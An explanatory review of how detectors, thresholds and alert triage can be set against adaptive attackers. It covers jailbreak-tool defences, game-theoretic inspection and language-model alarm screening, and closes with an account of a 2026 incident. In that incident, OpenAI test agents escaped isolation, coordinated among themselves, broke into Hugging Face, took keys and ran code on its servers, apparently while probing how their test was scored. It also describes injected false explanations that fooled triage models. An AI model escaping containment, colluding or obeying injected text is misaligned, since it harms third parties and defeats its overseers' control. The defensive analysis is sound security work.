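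Researchers tested a method called Contextual Misdirection via Progressive Engagement, which replaces a refusal with a friendly opening, some harmless text on a related subject and a follow-up question. Three automated attack tools each tried 50 harmful requests against two language models. With plain refusals, the researchers confirmed harmful replies to between 6% and 20% of the requests, depending on the tool and model. With misdirection, they confirmed a harmful reply to one of the 50 requests in one combination of tool and model, and none in the other five.

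The defence worked partly because the tools stopped at the first apparent success. One tool stopped after 6 or 7 tries on average, compared with 34 to 38 before. The researchers then warned one tool's judge about misleading replies and made it confirm each success by repeating the request. This attacker succeeded on 2 of 50 requests, compared with 5 of 50 against plain refusals. The difference is too small to show reliably how much misleading replies help against an attacker who expects them.

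The defence also misleads honest users whenever it mistakes a harmless request for an attack. Soosahabi and Namsani did not measure this, and they acknowledge that some users need a clear refusal as a warning or explanation.

### Making every try cost computing time

Computational puzzles add computing time to every attempt, including the successful ones. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that an email sender's computer should have to complete a puzzle that is slow to solve but very quick to check, an approach called proof of work. Someone who sends a few emails a day would barely notice, but a spammer would need a great deal of computing time.

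Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard proof-of-work puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that a machine costs a spammer about $1 a day, that the spammer wants another $1 in profit, and that advertisers might pay up to 0.1 cents per email. Spamming is then not worthwhile below 2,000 emails per machine per day, so each puzzle has to take about 43 seconds. An average machine sends about 60 ordinary emails a day, so the limit is about 33 times normal use. Spammers can buy machines that solve puzzles four times as fast, which reduces that margin to about eight times.

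Spammers can also make other people's computers do the work. If they control a million hijacked machines, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email requires puzzles that take 346 seconds each, and the margin shrinks to a factor of about four. Many honest users send far more email than the average. *Proof of Work can Work* (Liu and Camp, 2006) reports that Laurie and Clayton found the puzzles would interfere with 1% of legitimate activity on one estimate and 13% on another.

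Liu and Camp proposed making the puzzles easier for senders with a good record. They calculated that each email would take a spammer about 317 seconds and an ordinary sender about 13. The 13-second figure looks too low, because even a sender with the best record in this model has to solve a 50-second puzzle. In a simpler version, a new sender solves 350-second puzzles for the first 14 emails and 10-second ones after that, until a filter flags an email as spam.

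This improves the margin, but it depends on a filter to recognise spam, and Liu and Camp assume that the filter works 98% to 99% of the time. A spammer whose disguise fools the filter would earn a good record and pay the low price.

Puzzles would add even less to the cost of searching for that disguise. At $1 per machine per day, 43 seconds of computing costs about 0.05 cents. In the earlier example, the puzzles would add 10 cents to the $400.

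### Practising on a copy

An attacker can avoid most of these costs by training a similar detector and searching that one for blind spots. Disguises that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. Searching the substitute sends no queries to the real detector, so query limits, bans and misleading answers don't affect the search.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested how often images prepared on a copy of their image classifier, trained on the same data, would fool the original. Between 59% and 74% did when any wrong classification counted, and 18.8% did when the attacker needed a particular wrong answer. If each of an attacker's prepared disguises had an 18.8% chance of passing, and c and b stayed at $0.01 and $2, expected spending would fall from $400 to about $9.

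Training the real model on attacks prepared against several other models reduced the 18.8% to 1%, which would bring the expected spending back up to $199. But the model's error rate on unaltered images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

A good copy also requires suitable data, which is easier to collect from a server's traffic than from a bank's private payment records. With poor data, the copy is less accurate, so more of the prepared disguises fail on the real detector, and each failure can again lose the attacker an account or a card.

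## How should a defender set a detector when the attacker will respond to it?

An attacker who has studied a detector, by querying it or testing a copy, picks an attack to suit it. A defender can work out that choice in advance and set the detector accordingly. The tools for this come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on other people's decisions.

### Choosing a threshold

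Suppose an operator can set a detector's alarm threshold to low, medium or high. Investigating false alarms costs 90, 35 or 10 a day respectively, in, say, hundreds of dollars. An attacker who stays just under the threshold can do 10, 40 or 100 of damage a day. The operator stops anything larger before it does harm.

An engineer compares the settings by replaying a recorded attack of size 120. All three catch it, so the comparison depends only on false alarms, and the high threshold looks best. But a real attacker would shrink the attack to 100.

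| Threshold | False alarms | Loss expected from the test | Damage by an adaptive attacker | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Medium | 35 | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| High | 10 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The test ranks the worst setting first. An operator who plans for an adaptive attacker chooses the medium threshold and loses 75 a day.

Setting a detector that an attacker will respond to is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here the defender) moves first and a follower (the attacker) responds. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) describes how the leader solves such a game backwards. The leader works out the follower's best response to each possible first move, then picks the move whose response hurts the leader least.

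In general, the attacker sees the threshold θ and picks the attack a that maximises

(1 − p) g(a) − c(a) − pℓ

Here p is the chance that the detector catches attack a at threshold θ, g(a) is the attacker's gain if it doesn't, c(a) is the cost of carrying out the attack, and ℓ is what the attacker loses when caught, such as an account. If no attack gives a positive result, the attacker stays away. The defender picks the threshold that minimises

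F(θ) + D(θ, a*(θ))

where F is the cost of false alarms and D is the expected damage from the attacker's best response, a*. In the example, attacks cost nothing to mount, a caught attacker loses only the attack itself, and the attacker gains exactly what the operator loses. If each day's attack cost 45 to mount, nobody would attack the medium threshold, and the operator's loss there would fall from 75 to 35.

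### Keeping the threshold secret

If the attacker can't see the threshold, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The usual solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

No pair of fixed choices in the example meets this condition. If the attacker expects the medium threshold and does damage of 40, the operator would switch to the high threshold to lose 50 instead of 75. The attacker would then increase the damage to 100, and the operator would return to the medium threshold, catch the attack and lose only 35. The attacker would then go back to 40 and the cycle would repeat, much as it did between the spammer and the filter in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment.

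John Nash proved that a game with a finite number of options always has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. Here, the operator uses the medium threshold on 60% of days and the high one on 40%. An attack of 40 gets through every day. An attack of 100 gets through only on the high days, so it also gains 40 on average. False alarms add an average of 25 a day to the operator's loss, for a total of 65, which is 10 less than with the best fixed threshold.

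The operator can publish these odds, because an attacker who knows them still can't expect more than 40 a day. Only each day's draw has to stay secret. If the attacker learns it, damage is 40 on medium days and 100 on high days, and the average loss rises to 89. An operator who can't keep the draw secret should therefore use the medium threshold every day.

### When randomising helps

Umsonst and colleagues studied attacks on sensors in industrial plants and proved when randomising like this helps the defender. It helps if moving from the second-loosest threshold to the loosest saves less in false alarms than the damage the loosest permits. In the example, moving to the high threshold saves 25 and permits damage of 100. If it permitted damage of only 20, the operator should use the high threshold every day, whatever the attacker did.

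They also derived how often a defender who knows what the attacker wants should use each threshold. If the strictest threshold in use permits damage I₁ and the next strictest permits I₂, the defender picks the strictest with probability 1 − I₁/I₂, which gives the 60% above. False-alarm costs determine which thresholds are worth using, but not how often to use each.

In a simulation of four connected water tanks, the defender could choose among six thresholds, which produced a false alarm every 10 to a million time steps on average. At equilibrium, the defender never used the strictest threshold, and used the second strictest and the loosest a third of the time each. The attacker sized 96% of attacks to pass the two strictest thresholds in use, and tried the largest possible attack only 0.02% of the time. So the defender could often run a detector that very rarely raised false alarms without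 the attacker being able to exploit it.

In the model, an attacker gains nothing from an attack that the detector catches, an assumption that Umsonst and colleagues concede mostly favours the defender. Suppose that in the first example an attack of 100 still did damage of 30 before the operator stopped it. The attacker would then use it every day, and the operator would lose 83 with the 60/40 mix, more than with the fixed medium threshold. The operator could still randomise, but could use the high threshold on only one day in seven and would save less than 4 a day.

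The attacker must also not be able to work out the current threshold. Umsonst and colleagues argue that sensor readings don't reveal it, and they assume that each attack ends before the defender draws the next threshold. An attacker who can send queries could still find the threshold by trial and error, so a defence that answers queries would have to draw a new one often.

### Thresholds that follow the danger

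A threshold can also change on a schedule that the attacker knows. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, studied a city water network in which false pressure readings do more harm when demand is high. Their detector, which could be a cumulative-sum test, eventually catches every attack, but takes longer when the threshold is higher. The attacker chooses the hour to start and continues until detected.

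When each false alarm adds 8 units of loss, a detector set to the best fixed threshold takes six hours to detect an attack. The attacker starts in hour 9 and does 99 units of damage. About ten false alarms a day add another 83 units, bringing the total loss to 182.

The best schedule sets the threshold very high for the first 11 hours, very low from hour 12 to hour 15, and fairly low for most of the remaining day. The attacker knows this schedule, but one who starts at night gets caught when the threshold drops. Damage falls to 39 units and the total loss to 139, including 10 for each threshold change. The other 100 or so units come from false alarms and threshold changes, so nearly all of the improvement comes from making the detector more sensitive in the hours when that prevents the most damage. If each change adds 45 units or more to the loss, the operator does best to keep the threshold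 fixed.

Few operators would accept ten false alarms a day from one detector. The model also leaves out attacks that never raise an alarm, so it complements the limits on stealthy attacks but can't replace them.

### Inspecting the most valuable thefts most often

A defender can also randomise whether to inspect each event. *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) applies this to attackers who smuggle data out of a company's network. The detector gives each event a probability of inspection, and the attacker gains the event's value only if nobody inspects it.

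To hold the attacker's expected gain to V, the defender has to inspect an event worth R with probability at least 1 − V/R. With V = 50, this means inspecting half of the events worth 100 and three quarters of those worth 200. In both cases, the attacker gains 50 on average. Events worth 50 or less need no inspection.

A fixed threshold at 50 would limit the attacker to the same gain, but it would flag every legitimate transfer above 50, while the random rule flags only half of those worth 100. Because the random rule raises fewer false alarms, the defender can lower V further, until false alarms reach the permitted rate.

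The formula works only if the defender can see exactly what the attacker did. In practice, an attacker may send a stolen file through the same file-sharing service that employees use, and the detector measures only the combined activity. For this case, Petrova and colleagues trained a neural network in rounds. In each round, they searched for the attack that best exploited the current network, then adjusted the network to catch it while keeping false alarms near 5%.

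The researchers tested it on 20,000 real DNS queries, which computers send to look up internet addresses. Attackers can hide stolen data in the names they look up. The researchers estimated the attacker's gain from the length and randomness of these names.

| Detector | Attacker's expected gain | Value of the attacker's best theft if undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the attacker | 58.75 | 146.69 |
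| Best ordinary detector | 85.83 | 167.17 |
| Worst ordinary detector | 131.00 | 231.61 |

The attacker could steal data at a 46% higher rate against the best of the four ordinary detectors than against the trained network (Petrova and colleagues round this to 50%). The ordinary detectors flag whatever is statistically unusual, regardless of how much data it carries. The trained network made large thefts riskier, so the attacker's best option against it was a smaller theft. Even that had a 60% chance of detection, compared with 49% for the attacker's best option against the best ordinary detector.

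These gains come from a search through 30,000 random attacks on a detector with three features, so they are estimates and not upper limits.

### Does it hurt to reveal a defence?

Publishing the odds did not harm the operator in the threshold example. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion about image classifiers. In the paper, the defender uses either an ordinary model or one hardened against manipulated images. The attacker prepares images on a substitute model, which can also be ordinary or hardened.

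The researchers tried nine attacks on two standard image collections, using 181 models in all. On average, attacks worked better when the substitute was the same kind of model as the target. The table gives the target's error rate for one attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
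| Hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who reveals which model it uses does best with the hardened one. The attacker then uses a hardened substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither side sees the other's choice, the defender uses the ordinary model 21.5% of the time and the error rate is 36.07%. Revealing the choice therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

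Across the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, revealing the defender's choice helped the attacker in 11, by at most 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, revealing it helped the attacker by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on the other collection.

The experiment by Fenaux and colleagues measures what a defender loses by not randomising, which is very little. They conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, but their setup lets only a secretive defender randomise. A transparent one must stick to one kind of model, so transparency could never come out ahead. In a game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a defender who announces the odds of using each model but hides each choice does as well as one who hides both. A transparent defender allowed to do this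 would also have reached 36.07%.

Secrecy helps more when the attacker guesses wrong. An attacker who expected an ordinary model would have caused an error rate of 30.01% on the hardened one instead of 36.41%. However, a defender can't rely on this for long, because most sensible defenders would choose the hardened model and attackers can work that out. The study also covers only one disclosed fact, whether the model has a defence. Publishing the model's weights or training data would reveal far more.

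### Making the attacker hold back

Sometimes the attacker also wants the defence to accept what they send. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine-learning project that pays strangers to run its calculations on their computers. Checking each result would cost too much, so the project gives the same task to two computers. It accepts the results only if they are close together, and then uses their average. An attacker owns one of the two computers, and the project doesn't know which.

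Suppose the correct answer is a single number, an honest result is off by at most 1 in either direction, and the project accepts two results if they differ by at most 2. A false result that is off by 1 always passes, one off by 2 passes half the time, and one off by 3 almost never passes.

The attacker earns nothing from a rejected result, so they have a reason to limit the error. Suppose an attacker receives $10 for each accepted result and values each unit of squared error in the average at $2. An error of 1 is worth about $10.67 per task to them, while an error of 2 is worth only $6.58, so this attacker does best by staying at 1. An attacker who doesn't care about the payment and wants the largest expected squared error would choose an error of about 2.1, and the project would reject 55% of the pairs.

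If the project accepted a difference of up to 5, an error of 4 would always pass. A stricter limit allows less error but leaves fewer usable results. The project therefore has to announce a limit that balances the two, knowing that the attacker will respond to it. This is a Stackelberg game in practice as well as in theory, because such projects often run on a blockchain, where anyone can read the rule.

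Akbari Nodehi and colleagues solved this game for results that consist of many numbers, as most results in machine learning do. For each acceptance limit, they calculated the greatest error an attacker can cause at each probability of acceptance. These values form a curve, and the attacker's best choice always lies on it, however the attacker weighs money against damage. The worst attack adds an error of a fixed size in a random direction, or switches at random between two sizes.

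Standard error-correcting methods need more honest computers than dishonest ones. The game works without an honest majority, but only because the attacker wants to be paid. A saboteur who doesn't care about payment can stop the project from accepting anything by sending wildly wrong results every time, although the acceptance rule still keeps large errors out of the average.

### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

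Most of these models assume that the defender knows what each attack is worth to the attacker. The threshold example also assumed an attack every day. If an attacker is present only with probability π, the expected daily loss is 35 + 40π with the medium threshold and 10 + 100π with the high one, so the high threshold is better when π is below 42%. The random mix loses 25 + 40π, which is less than either when π is above 25%. The operator therefore needs only a rough idea of how common attacks are, and can keep the same mix across a wide range of attack probabilities.

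Umsonst and colleagues handle this uncertainty by giving the defender a list of possible attackers, each with a probability and an aim. Their list had five entries: one for each of the four tanks an attacker might target, and one for no attacker. The defender's odds of choosing each threshold were the same whether the chance of an attack was 40% or 100%, as long as the four targets were equally likely. When the two tanks where attacks do the most damage became by far the most likely targets, the defender began using a stricter threshold a third of the time.

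They suggest taking the list from a risk assessment, in which the operator records the system's weak points, how likely somebody is to exploit each, and how much harm would follow. The operator then has to make several guesses instead of one. The list also leaves out attacks that nobody has thought of, and Iqbal and colleagues count actions that nobody can anticipate among the largest problems in security. The defender could instead learn from experience. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm for their game that tries different acceptance limits and adjusts to how the attacker reacts. However, the defender suffers real losses while such an algorithm learns, and a patient attacker could behave mildly during that time.

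### When people don't calculate

Researchers have also trained models to account for the attacker's response. In 2011, Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer described prediction games, in which a learner commits to a model and whoever supplies the data then alters that data at a cost. Five years later, Moritz Hardt and colleagues applied a similar idea, which they called strategic classification, to people who change their own data to get a favourable decision. The decision-maker chooses the rule that will be most accurate after each person has made the change that benefits them most, net of its cost.

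Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose true credit score is at least 600. Approval is worth $300 to an applicant, and faking each extra point costs $20, so nobody will fake more than 15 points. The lender therefore sets the cutoff at 615. Everyone with a true score of 600 or more can reach it by faking at most 15 points, and nobody below 600 can. The lender's decisions are then all correct, but qualified applicants with true scores below 615 have to spend up to $300 on faking points to be approved.

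The rule also sets the wrong cutoff if people don't respond as calculated. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the calculating applicant with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains, losses and odds. In its default setting, a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. An applicant with a true score of 605 would have to spend $200 to reach the cutoff, but this feels like $450, so the applicant doesn't bother and the lender turns away a qualified customer. If everyone felt this way, the right cutoff would be about 607.

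Applicants may also fake more than a calculating person would because, according to prospect theory, people overrate small chances. In one version of Lv and colleagues' formula, a 5% chance feels like 13%. The extra faking may get applicants past a cutoff that allowed only for as much faking as a calculating person would do.

Lv and colleagues compared the two approaches on six datasets. When simulated people followed the psychological model, classifiers trained for calculating applicants lost 5 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, and classifiers trained for psychological biases were 9 to 13 points more accurate than them. When everyone calculated, the two approaches were about one point apart on five datasets, and the classifier trained for psychological biases was three points less accurate on the sixth.

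The simulated people had the same kinds of bias that the second set of classifiers was built to expect, so these results show the gain if the theory is right but don't test whether it is. The theory also probably describes a loan applicant better than a criminal group that runs thousands of attempts and records which ones succeed. Against such a group, it is safer to assume a calculating opponent. That assumption is also cautious when the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, because the attacker's mistakes can then only reduce the damage. This doesn't hold for the lender, which also loses money when applicants fail to cheat.

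### Finding the solution

A defender also has to be able to compute the best setting. With three thresholds this takes a few lines of arithmetic, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. Ghafouri and colleagues cite earlier work that used approximations because finding the best settings for several detectors at once requires a lot of computation.

For a single detector, Ghafouri and colleagues' algorithm avoids trying every schedule. It fixes a maximum amount of damage, finds the cheapest schedule that keeps every attack below it, and repeats this for each possible maximum. In the worst case, the number of steps grows with the sixth power of the number of time periods. A computer can easily handle the roughly 190 million steps for 24 hourly periods, but setting the threshold for every minute of the day raises the number to about 9 × 10¹⁸. Allowing only a few different thresholds greatly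 reduces the number of steps.

The number of combinations also grows quickly in the problem Umsonst and colleagues studied. With six thresholds and five types of attacker, a table of every combination of attacks has 7,776 columns. They showed that the defender can instead solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, with 42 unknowns.

Petrova and colleagues had to approximate the solution for detectors with many features. A grid that divides each feature into steps works well for one or two features. With five, they could use only four steps per feature, and with ten the calculation didn't finish within 24 hours. Their neural network took about three and a half hours for ten features and 14 hours for 20. They also tested a simplified version of the problem, where they could closely approximate the best possible result. Compared with that benchmark, the attacker gained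 about 6% more when the network was used with 20 features, while the grid was more than 15% worse with just five.

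## Can an attacker make the defence too expensive to run?

In the threshold games, each false alarm reduced the defender's payoff by a fixed amount. In practice, people have to investigate alarms, and an attacker may be able to trigger more than they can handle.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's network produces 100,000 events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and one of them is an attack. The detector catches every attack and flags only 0.1% of harmless events. It then raises one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms are real. In general, if a share b of events are attacks, and the detector flags a share d of attacks and a share f of harmless events, the share of alarms that are real is

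bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Because b is small, f matters much more than d. If the detector caught only 70% of attacks, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 1% to 0.7%. If it flagged 0.001% of harmless events instead of 0.1%, the share would rise to 50%.

The base-rate fallacy is the habit of overlooking how rare something is. Axelsson (2000) applied the idea to intrusion detection, assuming a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even with perfect detection, two thirds of alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, but only about 2% would be real at one in 1,000. Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in a detector once half its alarms were false. Beznosov (2012), in the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, passes on the advice to compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect.

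Analysts in a security operations centre read a company's alarms. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026), a cost model of such centres, uses a median of about 100 alarms a day and a maximum of nearly 1,000. At 15 minutes each, 100 alarms take 25 hours, about a day's work for three analysts.

Companies' own AI tools now add to the false alarms. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) presents a security vendor's review of about 73,000 alarms set off by such tools, of which only 0.02%, or about 15, were real attacks. Coding agents set off alarms because their normal work includes opening command lines and reading stored passwords, which intruders also do.

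### Setting off alarms on purpose

*CORTEX* (2025) cites the break-in at the US retailer Target as an example of real alarms being ignored among the noise. An attacker who can't get past a detector may therefore try to bury its real alarms in noise.

Suppose analysts can investigate 100 alarms a day and pick them at random. If an attacker adds 900 harmless alarms to the usual 100, the chance that analysts check the one real attack falls from nearly 100% to 10%. At one cent each, the extra alarms cost the attacker $9. Investigating all 900, at 15 minutes each and $50 an hour, would cost the defender $11,250.

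The attacker's real costs are likely to be higher. An analyst can dismiss 900 similar alarms from one address with a single decision, so the attacker has to vary them and spread them over many accounts or machines. An operator who sees a sudden flood also knows that something is wrong, even without knowing what. Flooding therefore suits an attacker who needs only a few hours.

A patient attacker can set off the same harmless alarm every day until somebody suppresses it. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), overloaded analysts write rules that silence whole categories of alarms, or look only at those the software rates as most severe. Both habits leave blind spots that a skilled attacker can use.

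### How often does a defender have to check?

A defender who can't investigate everything may still investigate enough to deter. Inspection games model this choice. Suppose a violation is worth G to the attacker if nobody inspects it and costs the attacker a penalty P if somebody does. With inspection probability q, the attacker expects

(1 − q)G − qP

This is zero or less when

q ≥ G / (G + P)

For example, a hospital clerk could sell a celebrity's medical record for $200, but would lose $1,800 in fines and wages if caught. The hospital needs to inspect 200/(200 + 1,800), or 10%, of the occasions when staff open such records. If an inspection recognises only half of violations, it has to inspect 20%.

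The result depends heavily on what the attacker can lose. If an outsider has the same $200 to gain but risks only a $2 account, the defender must inspect 99% of the time to deter them. Random checks mainly limit what such attackers gain, as in the inspection rule that Petrova and colleagues used for data theft.

Deterrence also requires the defender to commit to the inspection rate. Suppose each inspection costs the hospital $20 and prevents a $1,000 loss if it finds a violation. A hospital that decides case by case will inspect only if it expects at least 2% of cases to be violations. In the Nash equilibrium, the clerk therefore breaks the rules in 2% of cases and the hospital inspects 10% of all cases. Raising the penalty to $3,800 leaves violations at 2%, because the hospital responds by halving its inspection rate to 5%. If the hospital instead kept the original penalty and publicly committed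 to inspecting slightly more than 10% of cases, a calculating clerk would never break the rules. But the hospital would then be paying for inspections that never find anything, and would be tempted to cut them.

### Penalties and limited inspectors

A defender may have too few inspectors to reach the required rate everywhere. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies a defender who can inspect only one of n targets but can also choose the penalty. The defender announces the inspection probabilities and the penalty, and the attacker then picks the best target.

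With 100 equally tempting records and one inspection, each record has a 1% chance of being inspected. By the formula above, deterring a $200 violation requires a penalty of $19,800. Ten inspections reduce the required penalty to $1,800. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspectors who can each check only certain targets, and lets the penalty differ between targets.

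In theory, a defender could save on inspectors by threatening enormous penalties. Blocki and colleagues therefore count the penalty as a loss to the defender too, because heavy fines make a hospital a fearful and less productive place to work. The best policy is then harder to compute, because the attacker's expected loss is the product of two quantities that the defender chooses, and standard methods for convex problems no longer work. They found an algorithm that comes as close to the best policy as desired. For each possible attack, its running time grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of targets.

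### Attacks ranked just below the cut-off

Most centres rank their alarms and start at the top. If the analysts always stop at about the same place, an attacker can choose an attack that ranks just below that point.

Suppose the 100 false alarms a day consist of 20 severe and 80 moderate ones, and analysts have time for 20. An attack that sets off a severe alarm is worth $1,000 to the attacker, and one that sets off a moderate alarm is worth $400. An attacker who gets caught loses $3,000. Under strict ranking, the analysts check every severe alarm and no moderate ones, so the attacker can take $400 without any risk. Random checks can deter both attacks:

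| Alarm | Number a day | Attacker's gain | Inspection rate that deters | Checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | $1,000 | 25% | 5 |
| Moderate | 80 | $400 | 11.8% | 9.4 |

This takes the analysts fewer than 15 checks a day, and they have time for 20. But if the attacker has nothing to lose when caught, the best random policy is to check 64% of severe alarms and 9% of moderate ones, which lowers the attacker's expected gain only from $400 to $364.

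An attacker can also use false alarms to stop the inspections from deterring attacks. Each extra moderate alarm requires another 0.118 checks to keep the inspection rate at 11.8%. With 48 extra alarms a day, the analysts no longer have enough time to maintain that rate, so one of the two attacks becomes profitable again. This takes far fewer false alarms than hiding an attack among 900 others, because the attacker only has to push the inspection rate slightly below the level that deters attacks.

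In 2017, two groups modelled the ranking of alarms as a game between defender and attacker. According to *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), the defender in Laszka and colleagues' model chooses an order of priority before knowing how many alarms will arrive, and must investigate every alarm of one type before starting on the next. A later model relaxed the second requirement by letting the defender cap the effort spent on each type. In Schlenker and colleagues' model, both sides know the number of false alarms in advance. This simplifies the game but rules out an attacker who floods the defence with false alarms. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) includes several potential attackers, who may switch to another violation or give up when they learn the auditor's policy.

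More recent defences choose which alarms to investigate after seeing how many have arrived. *SAC-AP* (2022) trains such a policy by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The simulated attacker has a budget, uses up part of it with each attack, and knows the defender's policies from earlier rounds. A policy that reacts to the number of alarms can adjust to a flood of them, but it still can't investigate more than the defender's budget allows.

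### How many attacks can analysts find within a budget?

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how much the ranking matters when analysts have little time. The test used a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems, with 415,040 events a day and 26 types of attack. Canale counted the attacks that each method found before it reached a given number of false alarms.

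| Method | False alarms allowed a day | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for known attack patterns | 4,640 | 73% |
| The same rules | 100 | 1% |
| Combining signals about each person or device | 10 | 49% |
| Also linking related people and devices | 1 | 65% |

The last two methods keep a risk score r for each person, device or service. A suspicious event with weight w raises the score to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), and the methods raise an alarm once r reaches 0.7 and at least two signals agree. If each event has a weight of 0.1, the twelfth event in quick succession triggers the alarm. An intruder who tries many things from one account produces a single strong alarm instead of a dozen weak ones that analysts would ignore.

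These methods also give less weight to rules that fire often. In one version, a signal of strength s has weight s/(1 + f/10), where f is the number of times its rule fires per day. This lowers the ranking of routine false alarms, but an attacker might exploit it. Suppose a rule with s = 0.5 fires 10 times a day, so each signal has a weight of 0.25 and five signals raise an alarm. If the attacker sets the rule off 80 more times a day from other accounts, and the defence includes these in f, the weight falls to 0.05 and an alarm takes 24 signals. Canale did not test this attack.

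The defence also finds a smaller share of attacks within the budget as a company grows. With ten times as many people and machines, the share found within ten false alarms a day fell by half. These results come from favourable conditions, since the simulated company recorded everything and the defence could always tell which person owned which device. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's methods found the planted attacks within the budget only once.

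### When software investigates the alarms

Language models can now investigate alarms, which could remove the limit on analysts' time. In Canale's tests, a model took 0.9 to 6 seconds per alarm and dismissed 90% of the false ones, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks it examined. In the example of 100 false alarms and one real one, analysts would have only about ten false alarms to check, but in roughly a third of cases or more the model would have dismissed the real one too.

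Software that dismissed every alarm would save analysts the most work but miss every attack, so *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports the share of attacks that the software dismisses alongside the share of all alarms that it passes on to analysts.

How much a security centre saves by using language models depends on how much its analysts trust them. Casoria and colleagues found that most ways of using the models in a security centre lose money at current prices. If the most accurate models work with human checks, a centre can justify an up-front investment of about 10% of its operating costs. If those models work on their own, the figure rises to 80% to 90%. The largest savings therefore come from removing the human checks that might catch a wrongly dismissed attack.

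An attacker can also try to persuade the model by putting a false explanation for the suspicious activity in data the attacker supplies and the model reads, such as names and descriptions. In Canale's tests, these explanations made the model dismiss even more attacks. Where each investigation uses paid computing time, an attacker can also increase the defender's bill by setting off alarms that take the model a long time to resolve.

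Canale limited the damage by restricting what the model may decide. A fixed rule sends every alarm with a risk score of 0.9 or more directly to analysts, and the model can dismiss others only if it is at least 90% confident. In three simulated runs, the whole system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. Four fifths of the detected attacks reached the analysts regardless of what the model decided, and the model dismissed none of the other 25. An adaptive attacker tried to get seven attacks dismissed and failed each time, but seven is a small sample. If the true success rate were one in three, the attacker would still fail all seven times about 6% of the time.

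In three further runs, the system found 57% of attacks and the model wrongly dismissed four. The system found only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning. Most of these failures must happen in the earlier stages, so cheaper investigation would not fix them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Their task was to exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

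Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. The agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their own files, including passwords and access keys. A second flaw let the agents run their own code. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

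The agents made thousands of failed attempts, and Hugging Face's security team had to connect many weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes a passage that describes the successful route as "hidden inside the noise" of the failures. The agents probably didn't create this noise on purpose. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, although Hugging Face's first account also mentions decoy activity. An attacker who makes enough attempts can therefore burden a defence without planning to.

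Hugging Face did eventually detect the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model was sorting security signals, and that the connections between them revealed the attack. But Evron's *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, a set of notes from a talk by the team, reports that alarms had gone off at the wrong severity level. Analysts who work strictly down a list ranked by severity would reach such alarms late or never. The agents had spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for a severe alarm to reach somebody within minutes on any day.

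Hugging Face also used AI in its investigation, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. It says this would usually have taken days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. The team then switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop its agents. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged computers scanning the research network. Staff correctly traced the activity to a security test, but the on-call team advised that it could continue. Agents had already taken over an internal software server the day before. OpenAI shut that server down on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity again until July 19. More analysts would not necessarily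 have helped on June 27, because staff did investigate the alert and found an explanation that made it seem harmless.

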